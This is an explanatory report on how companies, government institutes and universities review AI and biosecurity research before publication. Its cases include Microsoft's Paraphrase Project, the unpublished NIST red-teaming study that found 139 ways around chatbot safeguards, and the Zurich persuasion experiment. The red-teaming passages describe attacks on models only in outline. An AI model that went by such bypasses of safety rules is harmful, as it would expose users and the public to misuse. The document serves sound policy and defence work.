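DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that a responsibility team of about 90 people was to leave DeepMind in early September and join Google's global affairs organization, which is closer to the company's lobbying. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. Their concern was about models, but a paper reviewer who answered to the lobbying department would face the same conflict of interest.

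### Contesting a refusal in public

Gebru's dispute became public because she wrote about it on Twitter and spoke to journalists. Some DeepMind researchers in Britain may find it harder to make a dispute public, because their contracts permanently forbid them to criticize Google.

The clause became public on 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, described it to the BBC. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left, posted the wording from an agreement he had signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". Kirsch had complained about the clause through a formal internal disclosure in September,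 and he says nothing changed.

There is no report that Google has used the clause against the author of a blocked paper, and the two researchers who exposed the clause had quit over military work. But the clause would clearly cover someone who wanted to say publicly that Google had suppressed their results for bad reasons.

British law gives only partial protection. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a contract term to the extent that it bars a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, and it must tend to show a failure such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A researcher whose blocked paper showed that a model gave dangerous medical advice might well qualify. One whose paper showed that Gemini did worse than GPT-4 on a test probably would not, though refusing to publish that paper would be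 harder to justify. An employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* suspected that if the ban was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also dropped the restriction on former employees from its contracts for new hires, but it has not changed existing contracts, and staff want the clause removed from those too. The new contracts still do not allow employees to criticize Google while they work there, which is when an author would most want to contest a refusal. Google says current staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels.

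## Microsoft's Paraphrase Project: a biosecurity paper held back and released in tiers

A team at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that orders for the matching DNA passed manufacturers' safety screening. The team restricted its paper because it feared one specific misuse, whereas few of the edits that leaked from Google's reviews would have protected anyone from harm. Team members have since explained in some detail how they restricted the paper, which *Science* published on 2 October 2025, nearly two years after the first draft.

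Biologists routinely order custom DNA from DNA synthesis companies and use it as the instructions for making a protein. A dangerous design on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes the protein, so the order is one of the few points at which a company can stop misuse. The review of the paper began because the researchers were worried. As far as the participants' accounts show, no form or list of topics triggered it.

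### From the first draft to the patch

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, tested the idea behind it on one well-known toxin, entirely on computers. The project's web page, *The Paraphrase Project*, dates their internal report to 27 October 2023.

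At the workshop Horvitz met Greg McKelvey, then a biosecurity official at the White House's National Security Council. In The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article from MIT's student newspaper, Horvitz remembers McKelvey holding the paper and telling him, "You probably don't want to distribute this." This was one official's advice, apparently with no order behind it, but the team kept the draft to a few trusted contacts. On a podcast from Microsoft Research, Horvitz also said that a biosecurity lead at the White House science office had called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. A zero day is a security flaw that defenders don't yet know about, so they have had no time to prepare. (The two officials may be the same person, placed in different offices.)

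The team then had to decide whom to tell. Microsoft's feature article *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team decided this with Jake Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already so close to the problem that there was little point in shutting them out, and that people without that expertise had no need to know. The rule is practical, but it selects people by ability without considering whether they can be trusted.

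Horvitz asked Microsoft's security executives how they handle unpatched software flaws. On their advice, the team organized itself like a computer emergency response team, a group that coordinates the repair of a flaw before anyone announces it. The team first approached two leading DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and dealt directly with their chief executives and chief scientists. Four suppliers took part in the finished study.

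Accounts of the timetable don't fully agree. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work on the fix, while Wittmann recalled on the podcast that all the major screening platforms had one within a week or two. Most likely, the quick fix dealt with the first toxin, and the team needed much longer to test it on other proteins, improve it and distribute it. The tests eventually covered 72 hazardous proteins. In about July 2024, the team disclosed the flaw and the fix to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries.

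The updated software still missed a small fraction of the redesigned proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

### Deciding what to publish

Wittmann said that the team wrote the paper within a month, then took one and a half to nearly two years to decide what to include. That decision seems to have been harder than the repair.

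Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an essay by Horvitz, describes consultations with government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted full publication so that other scientists could reproduce and build on the work, while others urged restraint. Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the paper, heard stronger versions of both views. Some people told the team that nobody should ever share such information because misuse could be catastrophic, and others said that nobody could build defences without sharing it. She concluded that biologists agree even less about information hazards than computer-security researchers do.

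The team couldn't satisfy both camps, so it considered the material piece by piece, asking what a malicious reader might do with each piece and whether making it public would change the risk at all. Alexanian said that this test, known as counterfactual uplift, allowed the team to publish more, presumably because free design tools already gave readers much of the same help.

The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz gave a milder account on the podcast, saying the referees asked for some of the sensitive details that the team had withheld. Both may be true, since editors often reject a manuscript and later accept a better version. Either way, such objections are an ordinary part of a referee's job. Readers who can't repeat a study have to take its results on trust, and the team wanted companies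 and governments to act on its findings.

*Science* had faced the same difficulty in 2012 with Fouchier's bird-flu paper, when nobody had a channel for sharing the withheld details. Horvitz's team created one by asking the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, to hold the sensitive material and decide who could see it. *Science* accepted the team's paper on those terms. As far as Microsoft knows, this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

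Tiered access made the *Science* paper more open than its redacted preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, which Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues had posted in December 2024. Alexanian said that they put a lot of information back in for the *Science* version. The scheme's critics should therefore compare it with the preprint as well as with full publication.

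The delay before July 2024 clearly gave some protection, because the suppliers used those months to repair their software. It is harder to argue that the fifteen months between the disclosure to the consortium and publication in *Science* did the same, since the consortium's members already had the repair. The team spent much of that time devising a way to publish the paper.

### How the access scheme works

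Anyone can learn from the paper what the problem was and how well the repairs worked. IBBIS controls the rest. Alexanian described three tiers, in rising order of concern:

- The redesigned protein sequences. Someone could produce similar ones with free tools, but a ready-made set would save some effort.
- The same sequences with a record of whether the screening software flagged each one.
- The team's code, which other researchers would need to reproduce the results or to build more robust screening.

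(Horvitz's essay also mentions low-risk summaries as the bottom tier, so the two of them may be counting differently.)

Suppose an engineer at a small DNA company in Brazil wants to test her own screening software on the redesigned sequences. She gives IBBIS her identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert biosecurity committee considers the request. Alexanian said the team modeled the procedure on the checks DNA suppliers already run on their customers. Reviewers presume that most applicants should get access and look for reasons to rule someone out. An applicant without a recognizable institution can explain why. If the committee approves, the engineer signs a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms before she receives anything. If it refuses, IBBIS sends her the reasons and invites her to reply.

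A written list of reasons is more than Gebru got from Google, but it is not a full appeal, because neither Microsoft nor Alexanian describes a second body that would consider the engineer's reply.

The remaining provisions cover the long term. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and if it has to close, a trusted organization will take over. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme in perpetuity, copying the arrangement for the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford. A restricted archive needs staff for as long as the restrictions last. Without them, nobody would answer legitimate researchers' requests, or the files might be left unguarded. The endowment should also leave IBBIS less dependent on Microsoft's goodwill than yearly grants would.

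IBBIS has a conflict of interest in deciding who should see the evidence. Its technical lead, Alexanian, co-authored the paper, and other co-authors work for DNA suppliers or makers of screening software. A scientist who suspected that the patches worked badly would have to request the data from an organization that helped write the paper. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated a critic unfairly, but it could guard against suspicion of unfairness by letting people with no connection to the project decide such requests.

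There seems to be no public count of the requests IBBIS has granted or refused, so outsiders have only the stated procedure to go on and can't tell whether access is as easy as Alexanian hoped. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues were satisfied enough with the scheme to use it again in July 2026, when they restricted the data from a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), through IBBIS. Their decision to reuse it tells us little about applicants' experience.

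*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, an August 2026 article, recommends that platforms for hazardous data keep an audit trail, a log of who has had access to what. IBBIS could publish yearly totals from such a log, including refusals and waiting times, without revealing anything dangerous.

### The case for publishing everything

The advisers who wanted full transparency had good arguments, including that restrictions keep out people who might find the next flaw. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University who praised the project, asked WBHM what unknown vulnerabilities remain. A graduate student with an unusual idea might answer part of that question if she could download the data freely, but she might not bother to apply to a committee for access.

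The restrictions also do the least to stop the most capable misusers. The project used free tools, and the team reasoned that a skilled person could repeat the first experiment within hours, so such a person gains little from the restricted files. The restrictions mainly hinder less skilled people, who would probably also struggle with the laboratory work that follows.

Such people seem to be rare. James Diggans, a co-author who runs biosecurity at Twist, said the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. He thought the number of people really trying to misuse biology might be "very close to zero". That figure leaves out anyone screening deterred or missed, but it suggests that few people would be waiting for the data.

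The hazard may also have been smaller than it first appeared. Nobody made the redesigned proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Wittmann and colleagues cite a laboratory study that tested the approach on harmless proteins and suggests that current tools may not be able to change a protein enough to escape the updated screening while keeping it functional.

Finally, a field that redacts all its evidence will have trouble convincing people that the danger is real. Alexanian met scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design and had read several papers warning about AI and biosecurity. Many of those papers contained little data, often because their authors feared information hazards. The scientists found the Paraphrase preprint much more convincing because it included data.

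These arguments don't show that the team should have released everything. A small number of attackers is only somewhat reassuring if one success could kill a great many people, and nobody can recall a file once it is online. The restriction also does little harm if genuine researchers get access quickly, which is why the missing figures matter. But the case for restriction is weakest for the sequences alone. Alexanian herself claimed only that they might make a misuser's life "a bit easier". If the reassuring laboratory results hold up, that tier would be the natural place to try the declassification clause.

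### A warning with the evidence withheld

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and co-authors published a similar warning about AI in drug discovery. They had tested whether a system for designing medicines could propose nerve agents instead. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons and unknown molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The team described the result but did not openly publish the structures or make any of the molecules. David Relman, a Stanford researcher, told WBHM that they had considered the structures "way too dangerous".

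That warning came with no fix comparable to the software patch. Horvitz says his team was the first to use a gatekeeper of this kind for a scientific publication, so Urbina's readers had no equivalent way to apply for the withheld structures. They could not easily check how many of the 40,000 were plausible and had to take the alarming figure largely on trust.

The Paraphrase authors also made the main judgment themselves. They took advice from many people, but Alexanian said they settled the tiers after long discussion among themselves. Outsiders had more influence on what happened next. *Science* refused to accept an account that nobody could reproduce, and IBBIS took over decisions about access. An author who overestimates a file's danger can do less damage under this arrangement, because other scientists can still ask to see it.

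### Why it worked, and what most AI papers lack

The most important condition was that DNA suppliers could fix the weakness by updating their screening software, without changing how biologists work. Confidentiality gave them time to do this and could end once they had. Many of the hazards that worry AI researchers, such as convincing fake articles or faster training methods, have no comparable fix.

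The team also had few companies to notify, since only a handful make the screening software, and it could reach the larger suppliers through the consortium. The suppliers were also pleased to hear from Microsoft. Diggans said his first reactions were gratitude and excitement. AI companies may be less welcoming to a researcher who has found a flaw in their main product.

The nearest AI equivalent is probably a paper on a prompt that bypasses the safety rules of several companies' chatbots. The authors can warn each company, which can change the model on its own servers. But if the prompt also works on models whose weights are public, thousands of people may be running copies that no company can update. Even fixable flaws can be too numerous to repair in time, as Anthropic found with Mythos.

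The third condition was a willing journal. *Science* could offer the team something it wanted, and its editors were prepared to publish a paper even though most readers would not see all the evidence. AI researchers can post a preprint without negotiating with anyone. They could still deposit their data with a body like IBBIS, but nobody would make them. The Paraphrase team's own preprint left out a good deal, and the team devised the access scheme because the referees complained. Without that pressure, the details might have stayed unpublished.

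Microsoft also had unusual resources. Its chief scientist could call the head of a DNA company, consult the White House and endow a nonprofit, which a doctoral student who found a comparable flaw could not do. Alexanian wants IBBIS to set up a permanent channel that AI developers can use before publishing a paper to warn the people who need to respond. By October 2025 she was discussing similar access schemes with other groups. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes extending tiered access from data to AI tools.

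An established process for publishing such papers might also save time. Wittmann hoped other teams would not have to spend another year and a half working out how to publish, and Alexanian advised, "Let's do it faster next time." The tools the team had tested were two years old by the time *Science* published the paper. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months.

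## Government institutes and national laboratories

Government officials advised Microsoft's team on the Paraphrase paper but apparently had no power to stop it. Governments also do their own AI research, mostly by testing companies' models, and must decide what to publish.

### What changes when the reviewer is a state

Government testers often work with knowledge that the law forbids them to publish. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave this as a reason for Britain to set up its own testing body, arguing that only governments can evaluate risks to national security because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A tester has to know how a weapon works to find out whether a chatbot can help someone build it, so the test questions can be as hazardous as the answers.

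The models usually belong to companies, which expect testers to protect their trade secrets. British and foreign developers share information with the institute voluntarily, so a company that disliked a report could refuse early access to its next model. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the risk gives testers a reason to be tactful.

Ministers may also have reasons to hold back a finding, such as wanting to attract AI companies or protect a policy that the finding would undermine. But taxpayers pay for the research, so they have a claim to see it that they don't have with a company's internal studies.

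Suppose a government tester finds a way to make a popular chatbot explain how to disable the alarms at a power station. The security services would want to keep the method quiet, and the company would want time to fix it. A minister about to announce a new data center with the same company might prefer not to hear about it. People who live near the power station would want to know that the chatbot is unsafe, but they wouldn't need the exact prompt.

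### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. It is part of a government department, and its job is to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI. It is not a regulator and does not decide whether companies may release their models.

The institute publishes quite a lot, including its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, which drew on two years of evaluations. It can also publish quickly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days later.

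Other findings go to a smaller audience. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists its main readers as the rest of the British government, the US government, national security partners and similar institutes abroad. The institute tells developers about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards in their models so they can fix them. It warns that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive.

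The agenda shows roughly what the institute is willing to publish. It describes the research on cyberattacks in some detail, including a set of more than 80 automated tests. For research on crime, it explains how the institute grades a model's answers and prints one sample question, about hiding embezzlement from auditors, but not the full set. The sample question would not help an embezzler, but the full set would give readers a list of crimes to try, and a developer could use it to train a model to pass the test without making the model any safer. The agenda does not cover the details of the research on dual-use science, as a footnote states.

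The institute does publish some work on that subject, however. In October 2026 it posted two studies of biological AI on its blog, *Updates on AISI's work*. The first found that developers can make protein models safer by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, but that the protection may not survive fine-tuning. The institute evidently thought that warning developers not to rely on filtering alone was worth the risk of giving misusers a hint about how to get around it.

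The second study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. The answer affects anyone who publishes a paper but restricts the code, as Microsoft's team did. In 2019, a student team rebuilt GPT-2 using about $50,000 worth of computing. If an agent can now rebuild a comparable tool from a paper alone, restricting the code will delay misuse much less than it used to.

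There seems to be no public account of who signs off the institute's reports. The founding document says the institute would share findings "appropriately" but does not define the word. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a security official, a minister or the company that owns the model can remove a passage, or whether the scientists can object. The six days between the Mythos announcement and the institute's report suggest that any such review can be fast, though the testers may have had access before the announcement.

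The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives transparency, public understanding and trust as reasons for publishing, along with a wish to highlight the institute's "world‑leading technical work". This last aim is public relations, which does little harm in a report on other people's models but would be a poor guide to what to do with a study in which the institute's own methods had failed.

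Sometimes the company that was tested announces the findings itself. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI described in a blog post how American and British government testers had examined its products and what they had found. This makes the findings public and gives the company credit for cooperating, but it also lets the company choose how to describe them.

### NIST's editorial review

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, is much more open about its procedure. Its scientists may not send a manuscript to an outside publisher until an Editorial Review Board has approved it. According to NIST, five people typically read each paper: the author's group leader, two technical reviewers, the division head and a board member. The board's chair then makes a quick final check.

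The readers look for clear writing, conclusions that follow from the data, and a stated uncertainty for every measurement. They also enforce NIST policy, including the use of metric units. The published criteria don't cover whether somebody could misuse the results, so a paper that explained how to break into a chatbot could meet all of them. Readers might still object, but the procedure doesn't prompt them to.

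NIST evaluates commercial products only under a formal agreement, and it tells authors to avoid brand names where they can. This policy is sensible for an agency that must not appear to endorse any firm's products. But it matters a good deal for AI, because the systems that most need testing are commercial products and the public would want to know which one failed.

According to NIST's *Summary Report on Scientific Integrity*, which dates from about 2011 and is still on the agency's website, a board that turns down a paper must recommend changes that would make it acceptable. Authors who disagree can raise the matter with the chair and, if that fails, appeal through the head of their unit to NIST's director. This process is far better than what Google offered Timnit Gebru, who never received the objections to her paper in writing.

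The same summary commits NIST to publishing its results "openly, widely, and promptly". If an agreement with an outside organization would delay publication for more than three months after the work is finished, a senior official has to approve the delay.

### Release review at a nuclear laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy, checks papers mainly for secrets. Templeton (2021), in *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles*, wrote a guide to the procedure for one group of its staff, and a 2024 page from Los Alamos National Laboratory explains which documents need it. Together they describe these steps:

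1. The author works out whether the document needs a release review. Scientific or technical material that will leave the laboratory under its name does, including journal articles, theses and talks at open conferences.
2. The author uploads it to an online system and fills in a form, which asks who paid for the work, whether it contains anything patentable and who the intended readers are.
3. The author names two reviewers, who must be different people. One is a line manager. The other is a derivative classifier, someone with the training and authority to judge whether a document contains classified information.
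4. After both have reviewed the document, the laboratory's Classification Office checks it too.
5. The office assigns a number that marks the document either for unlimited release or, if it is unclassified but still needs controls, for a restricted audience.

Classified documents go through a separate system on a separate network.

Templeton's guide lets authors choose from a list of four classifiers, so an author in a hurry could pick the most lenient one. The Classification Office is a useful safeguard because the author doesn't choose who works there. The procedure also depends on the classifiers being authorized. In *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents*, the Energy Department's inspector general followed up an anonymous complaint that a Los Alamos employee had been impersonating a classifier for more than a year. The report made four recommendations for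 keeping unauthorized people out of the job.

Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory, told staff in its *2013 Annual Awareness Training* that public release required reviews for sensitivity, intellectual property and export control, as well as for secrets. Staff had to treat all technical information as export-controlled until a review found that it was public. Sandia therefore restricted information by default, as MIRI did, but it gave every author a standard way to get a paper released.

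Classification review is narrower than hazard review. *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*, a summary by the Energy Department contractor UCOR, defines a classified subject area as any area for which officials have written classification guidance. Even a harmless document in such an area needs a classifier's approval, while a dangerous document outside one may not get much attention. If a Los Alamos programmer discovered a training method that made AI models much better at writing malicious software, a classifier who found no guidance on the subject would have little basis for stopping the paper. The manager might stop it, but would have no criteria to apply.

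Written guidance makes decisions more consistent. Two people trained to classify research with the same guide should usually agree, whereas the H5N1 advisory board reversed its recommendation within months. For AI, someone would first have to write the guide, and it would probably be out of date by the time it was finished.

### The intelligence agencies' rule

The strictest American rule covers the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's spy agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Requires Pre-Publication Review of All Public Information* describes the April 2014 version. Employees, former employees and contractors needed approval before releasing anything about the office's work, the intelligence agencies or national security, even if it was unclassified. The rule also applied to speech, so they needed permission to answer questions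 on a conference panel. Anyone who ignored the rule could face civil and administrative penalties and lose their security clearance.

Authors could support a request by showing that their facts came from unclassified sources, but they could not cite known leaks. A former analyst might therefore have been unable to mention facts that newspapers had already widely reported. Such facts would be the easiest to approve under a test of counterfactual uplift. The office may have had another reason for excluding leaks, since an official who repeats a leak also confirms it.

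The public affairs office also checked official statements for consistency with the ODNI's "position or message". This was a reputational review, much like the check on tone at Google. Unlike Google's research review, however, the rule exempted private books, articles and blogs, so a retired analyst could criticize the agency as long as the text contained no protected information.

The federation, which campaigns against excessive government secrecy, wrote that the rule would inhibit informal contact between officials and the public, as intended. It doubted that such indiscriminate barriers served even the intelligence agencies. In another post, it complained that prepublication review in general had become more onerous, contradictory and disruptive. An AI laboratory that copied the rule would have the same trouble, because researchers who needed approval for every conversation would either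 stop talking to outsiders or stop asking for permission.

### The unpublished red-teaming study

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days red-teaming AI systems, or trying to make them break their own safety rules. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes such tests. The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, and the organizers completed a report. Despite its commitment to prompt publication, NIST never published the report, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarizes a WIRED investigation.

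The organizers later wrote in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) that 457 people had enrolled in an online qualifying round and that the red-teamers came from its 30 highest scorers. (The Decoder's figure of 40 may include other people who were there.) Four companies had applied to have their systems tested. The red-teamers formed two teams and tried to produce six kinds of harmful output, which the organizers had taken from NIST's list of generative AI risks. They also judged whether the list was useful for this kind of testing. Some of its categories were too vague, according to The Decoder.

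Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report had been held back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, officials may have acted without an order from the new government, because they could guess what would be unwelcome. One participant suspected the problem was the new administration's hostility to work on diversity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

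The political explanation is plausible, but it comes from anonymous sources, and some of the evidence complicates it. A former NIST employee told WIRED that releasing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. The new administration itself called for the same kind of red-teaming in its AI action plan of July 2025, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since discussed red-teaming competitions on its research blog. However, the plan also ordered NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from the framework that the exercise had used. Even if red-teaming in general was acceptable, a report that took those categories seriously would have been awkward.

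A list of 139 ways around safeguards would help people who wanted to misuse the systems. One of the targets was Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download, so Meta can't repair every copy. This hazard would justify redacting the report, but not withholding all of it. Company representatives attended the exercise, so they could have started on repairs immediately. NIST could have removed the methods and published the number of successful attacks on each system, along with the criticism of its own framework, which would not have helped an attacker. None of the people whose accounts The Decoder relays gave misuse as the reason for withholding the report.

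NIST's ordinary rules might also have caused trouble, because the report concerned named commercial products. But the firms had volunteered, and a reviewer could have replaced their names with letters. It is not known whether the report reached the Editorial Review Board, so it is unclear whether its authors could have used the appeal procedure.

The full report still does not seem to have been published. Kennedy and colleagues wrote that their talk at a 2025 workshop would discuss the significant results, but their short paper includes none of them. They named NIST as their partner in the online round, but described their partner in the Arlington exercise only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". Without the report, outsiders cannot check how the organizers counted the 139 methods or whether many of them were variations on a few.

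### Testing with television spoilers

In November 2025 NIST published a report on a related pilot study, which had supplied the online qualifying round. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues described tests of seven applications from five organizations. One task was to make a chatbot reveal the plot of a television series to someone who had asked not to know it. Another was to make a meal planner suggest ingredients forbidden by the dietary restrictions it was supposed to respect.

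NIST (2025) explained that the spoilers in these tasks stood in for private, proprietary and dangerous information. A tester who tricks a chatbot into revealing how a series ends has shown that its safeguards can fail, and the transcript is safe to publish. NIST could therefore publish the instructions to testers in full. It labeled the applications in its sample results A, B and C, which spared the companies embarrassment.

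Substituting harmless secrets, such as the ending of a drama series, for dangerous information is an easy way to make a study publishable, but researchers have to plan for it before testing starts. A developer may guard weapons information far more carefully than spoilers, so a failure on spoilers is weak evidence about the danger that concerns people. The Arlington exercise tested the real categories of harm, which made its results more informative but harder to release.

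## Universities: Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A scientist at NIST needs a board's approval before sending a paper to a journal, but a university researcher can usually submit one without approval. Most academics are familiar with an earlier check by an institutional review board (IRB), which concerns the people who take part in a study. In 2020 a group at Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review, a separate check on harm to everyone else. Researchers go through it when they apply for certain grants, long before they have a paper to publish.

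### What an ethics board may consider

Many AI projects never reach an IRB because boards like Stanford's do not count the study of an algorithm as research on human subjects. When a project does involve people, such as volunteers who rate a chatbot's answers, the board checks how the team treats them. Under the Common Rule, it does not consider what others might later do with the results.

SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, has tried to widen this remit a little. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) recommended that boards also consider outsiders whom a study exposes to more than minimal risk, such as the sexual partner of someone testing a new contraceptive. The committee wanted to limit this duty. It acknowledged that research on data that cannot be traced to individuals escapes review, even though the published conclusions may harm a whole community. It assigned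 responsibility for that harm to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, among others, which may mean in practice that nobody takes responsibility.

Boards can take a broader view if their institution lets them. Since 2013, Microsoft Research has run an ethics review that considers communities and societies as well as participants. Universities may also have committees for dual-use research of concern, but those were designed for biology.

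### Minnesota and Zurich

Two studies show what an ethics board can miss or fail to stop. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet. Using false identities, they emailed a few patches to the volunteers and engineers who maintain it. Each patch fixed a small bug but introduced the conditions for a worse one. They said they pointed out the flaws before anyone could merge the patches.

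Wu and Lu later explained that they did not ask the IRB beforehand because they did not think they were doing research on humans. When they did ask, the board agreed and gave them an exemption letter. The maintainers had spent time checking deliberately bad code, and they felt that they had been human subjects. In April 2021, after another member of Lu's group sent more dubious patches, a senior maintainer announced that Linux would reject contributions from the university. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

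Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to test how well AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. The university's ethics committee saw a problem in advance. In 2024 it advised the team to justify its approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but this advice was not binding. Over about four months, the team posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments without telling anyone, although the forum prohibited undisclosed AI content. The team presented some of its accounts as belonging to a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a model had guessed the recipient's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

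The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. By then the university had formally warned the lead researcher, but it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After a public outcry and a threat of legal action from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish.

Both disputes were about how the researchers had treated people, which is close to what ethics boards usually review. The findings posed a separate hazard. Wu and Lu had described how to choose patches that hide a flaw, and the Zurich team had tested whether profiling strangers makes them easier to persuade. Neither board is known to have asked how an attacker or a propagandist might use the results. Both teams gave up publication because of their conduct, after drafts were already circulating, so their decisions did little to limit access to the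 methods.

### How the Stanford review works

The Stanford scheme began with an email about a rejected grant application, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. In the email, the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that IRBs consider risks to human subjects but not to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who had worked on the application, developed the idea into a plan with Satz, the political scientist Margaret Levi and the bioethicist David Magnus.

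The group needed a way to make researchers take part in the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Bernstein told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) that the group had "one point of leverage", the moment when researchers apply for internal funding. HAI agreed to withhold its grants until applicants had completed the ESR.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the procedure:

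1. Applicants attach a statement to their proposal, usually of about a page. It describes the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. It also sets out principles for reducing those risks and explains how the team will apply them in its own design.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and forwards only those it would like to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each one. One knows the general field, and the other brings a different perspective, for instance from history or medicine. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
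4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. All applicants receive the written comments, but only some have to reply.
5. The exchange continues by email or in a meeting until the panel is satisfied or gives up. The panel then makes a recommendation, HAI takes the final decision, and the money can go out.

The first comments are anonymous to avoid conflict between colleagues. Google also kept its reviewers anonymous in the Gebru case, but Stanford applicants get the comments in writing and can respond before the decision.

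The organizers added the requirement about principles and design after seeing early statements in which researchers named a risk and then argued it was unlikely. Applicants can still argue this, but they must also say what their team will do about the risk.

### The first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams, 39 percent of the total, to respond to its concerns. Three seed-grant teams went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every project, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

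Applicants wrote most often about unrepresentative data, while panelists most often raised harm to particular groups. Misuse was also a common subject. Applicants mentioned dual use in their statements for ten of the 35 seed proposals, and panelists raised it as a new concern in eight responses.

A project on satellite images shows how the panel handled misuse. The applicants wanted to build models for environmental work and admitted that authoritarian states might use them for surveillance. They thought the added risk (the counterfactual uplift) was small because such states could already collect the data they needed. Panelists pointed out that this was an assumption and suggested gathering data on how people in each area are currently watched, but they did not require an answer, and the money was released before anyone tested the assumption.

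Another team planned to develop noninvasive stress sensing for the workplace, which an oppressive employer might use to monitor staff. The panel sent the proposal back because the team had promised to take privacy seriously without saying how. After two rounds, the researchers agreed to explain the privacy protections in every paper from the project. Among the published examples, this is about the closest to a decision about publication, and it added information to the papers rather than removing any.

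Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, although 37 percent of those the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if required. Overall, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project. The sample is small, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent for that figure.

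The interviews suggest more modest effects. Four of the 16 grantees interviewed could name a concrete change they had made, including an engineer whose team was considering making privacy its main research question. Another six expected the review to shape work that had barely started. One researcher could not act on the panel's comments because they concerned data the team had already collected. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how the participants had behaved before, and that some had applied for the grants because of the review. The survey also could not show whether any project became less dangerous.

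Several participants wanted more help. One complained that the panel listed concerns without saying how serious they were, so researchers still had to decide whether the benefits outweighed them. That is the hardest question in a hazard review, and applicants are not the best people to answer it alone.

### Later results and imitators

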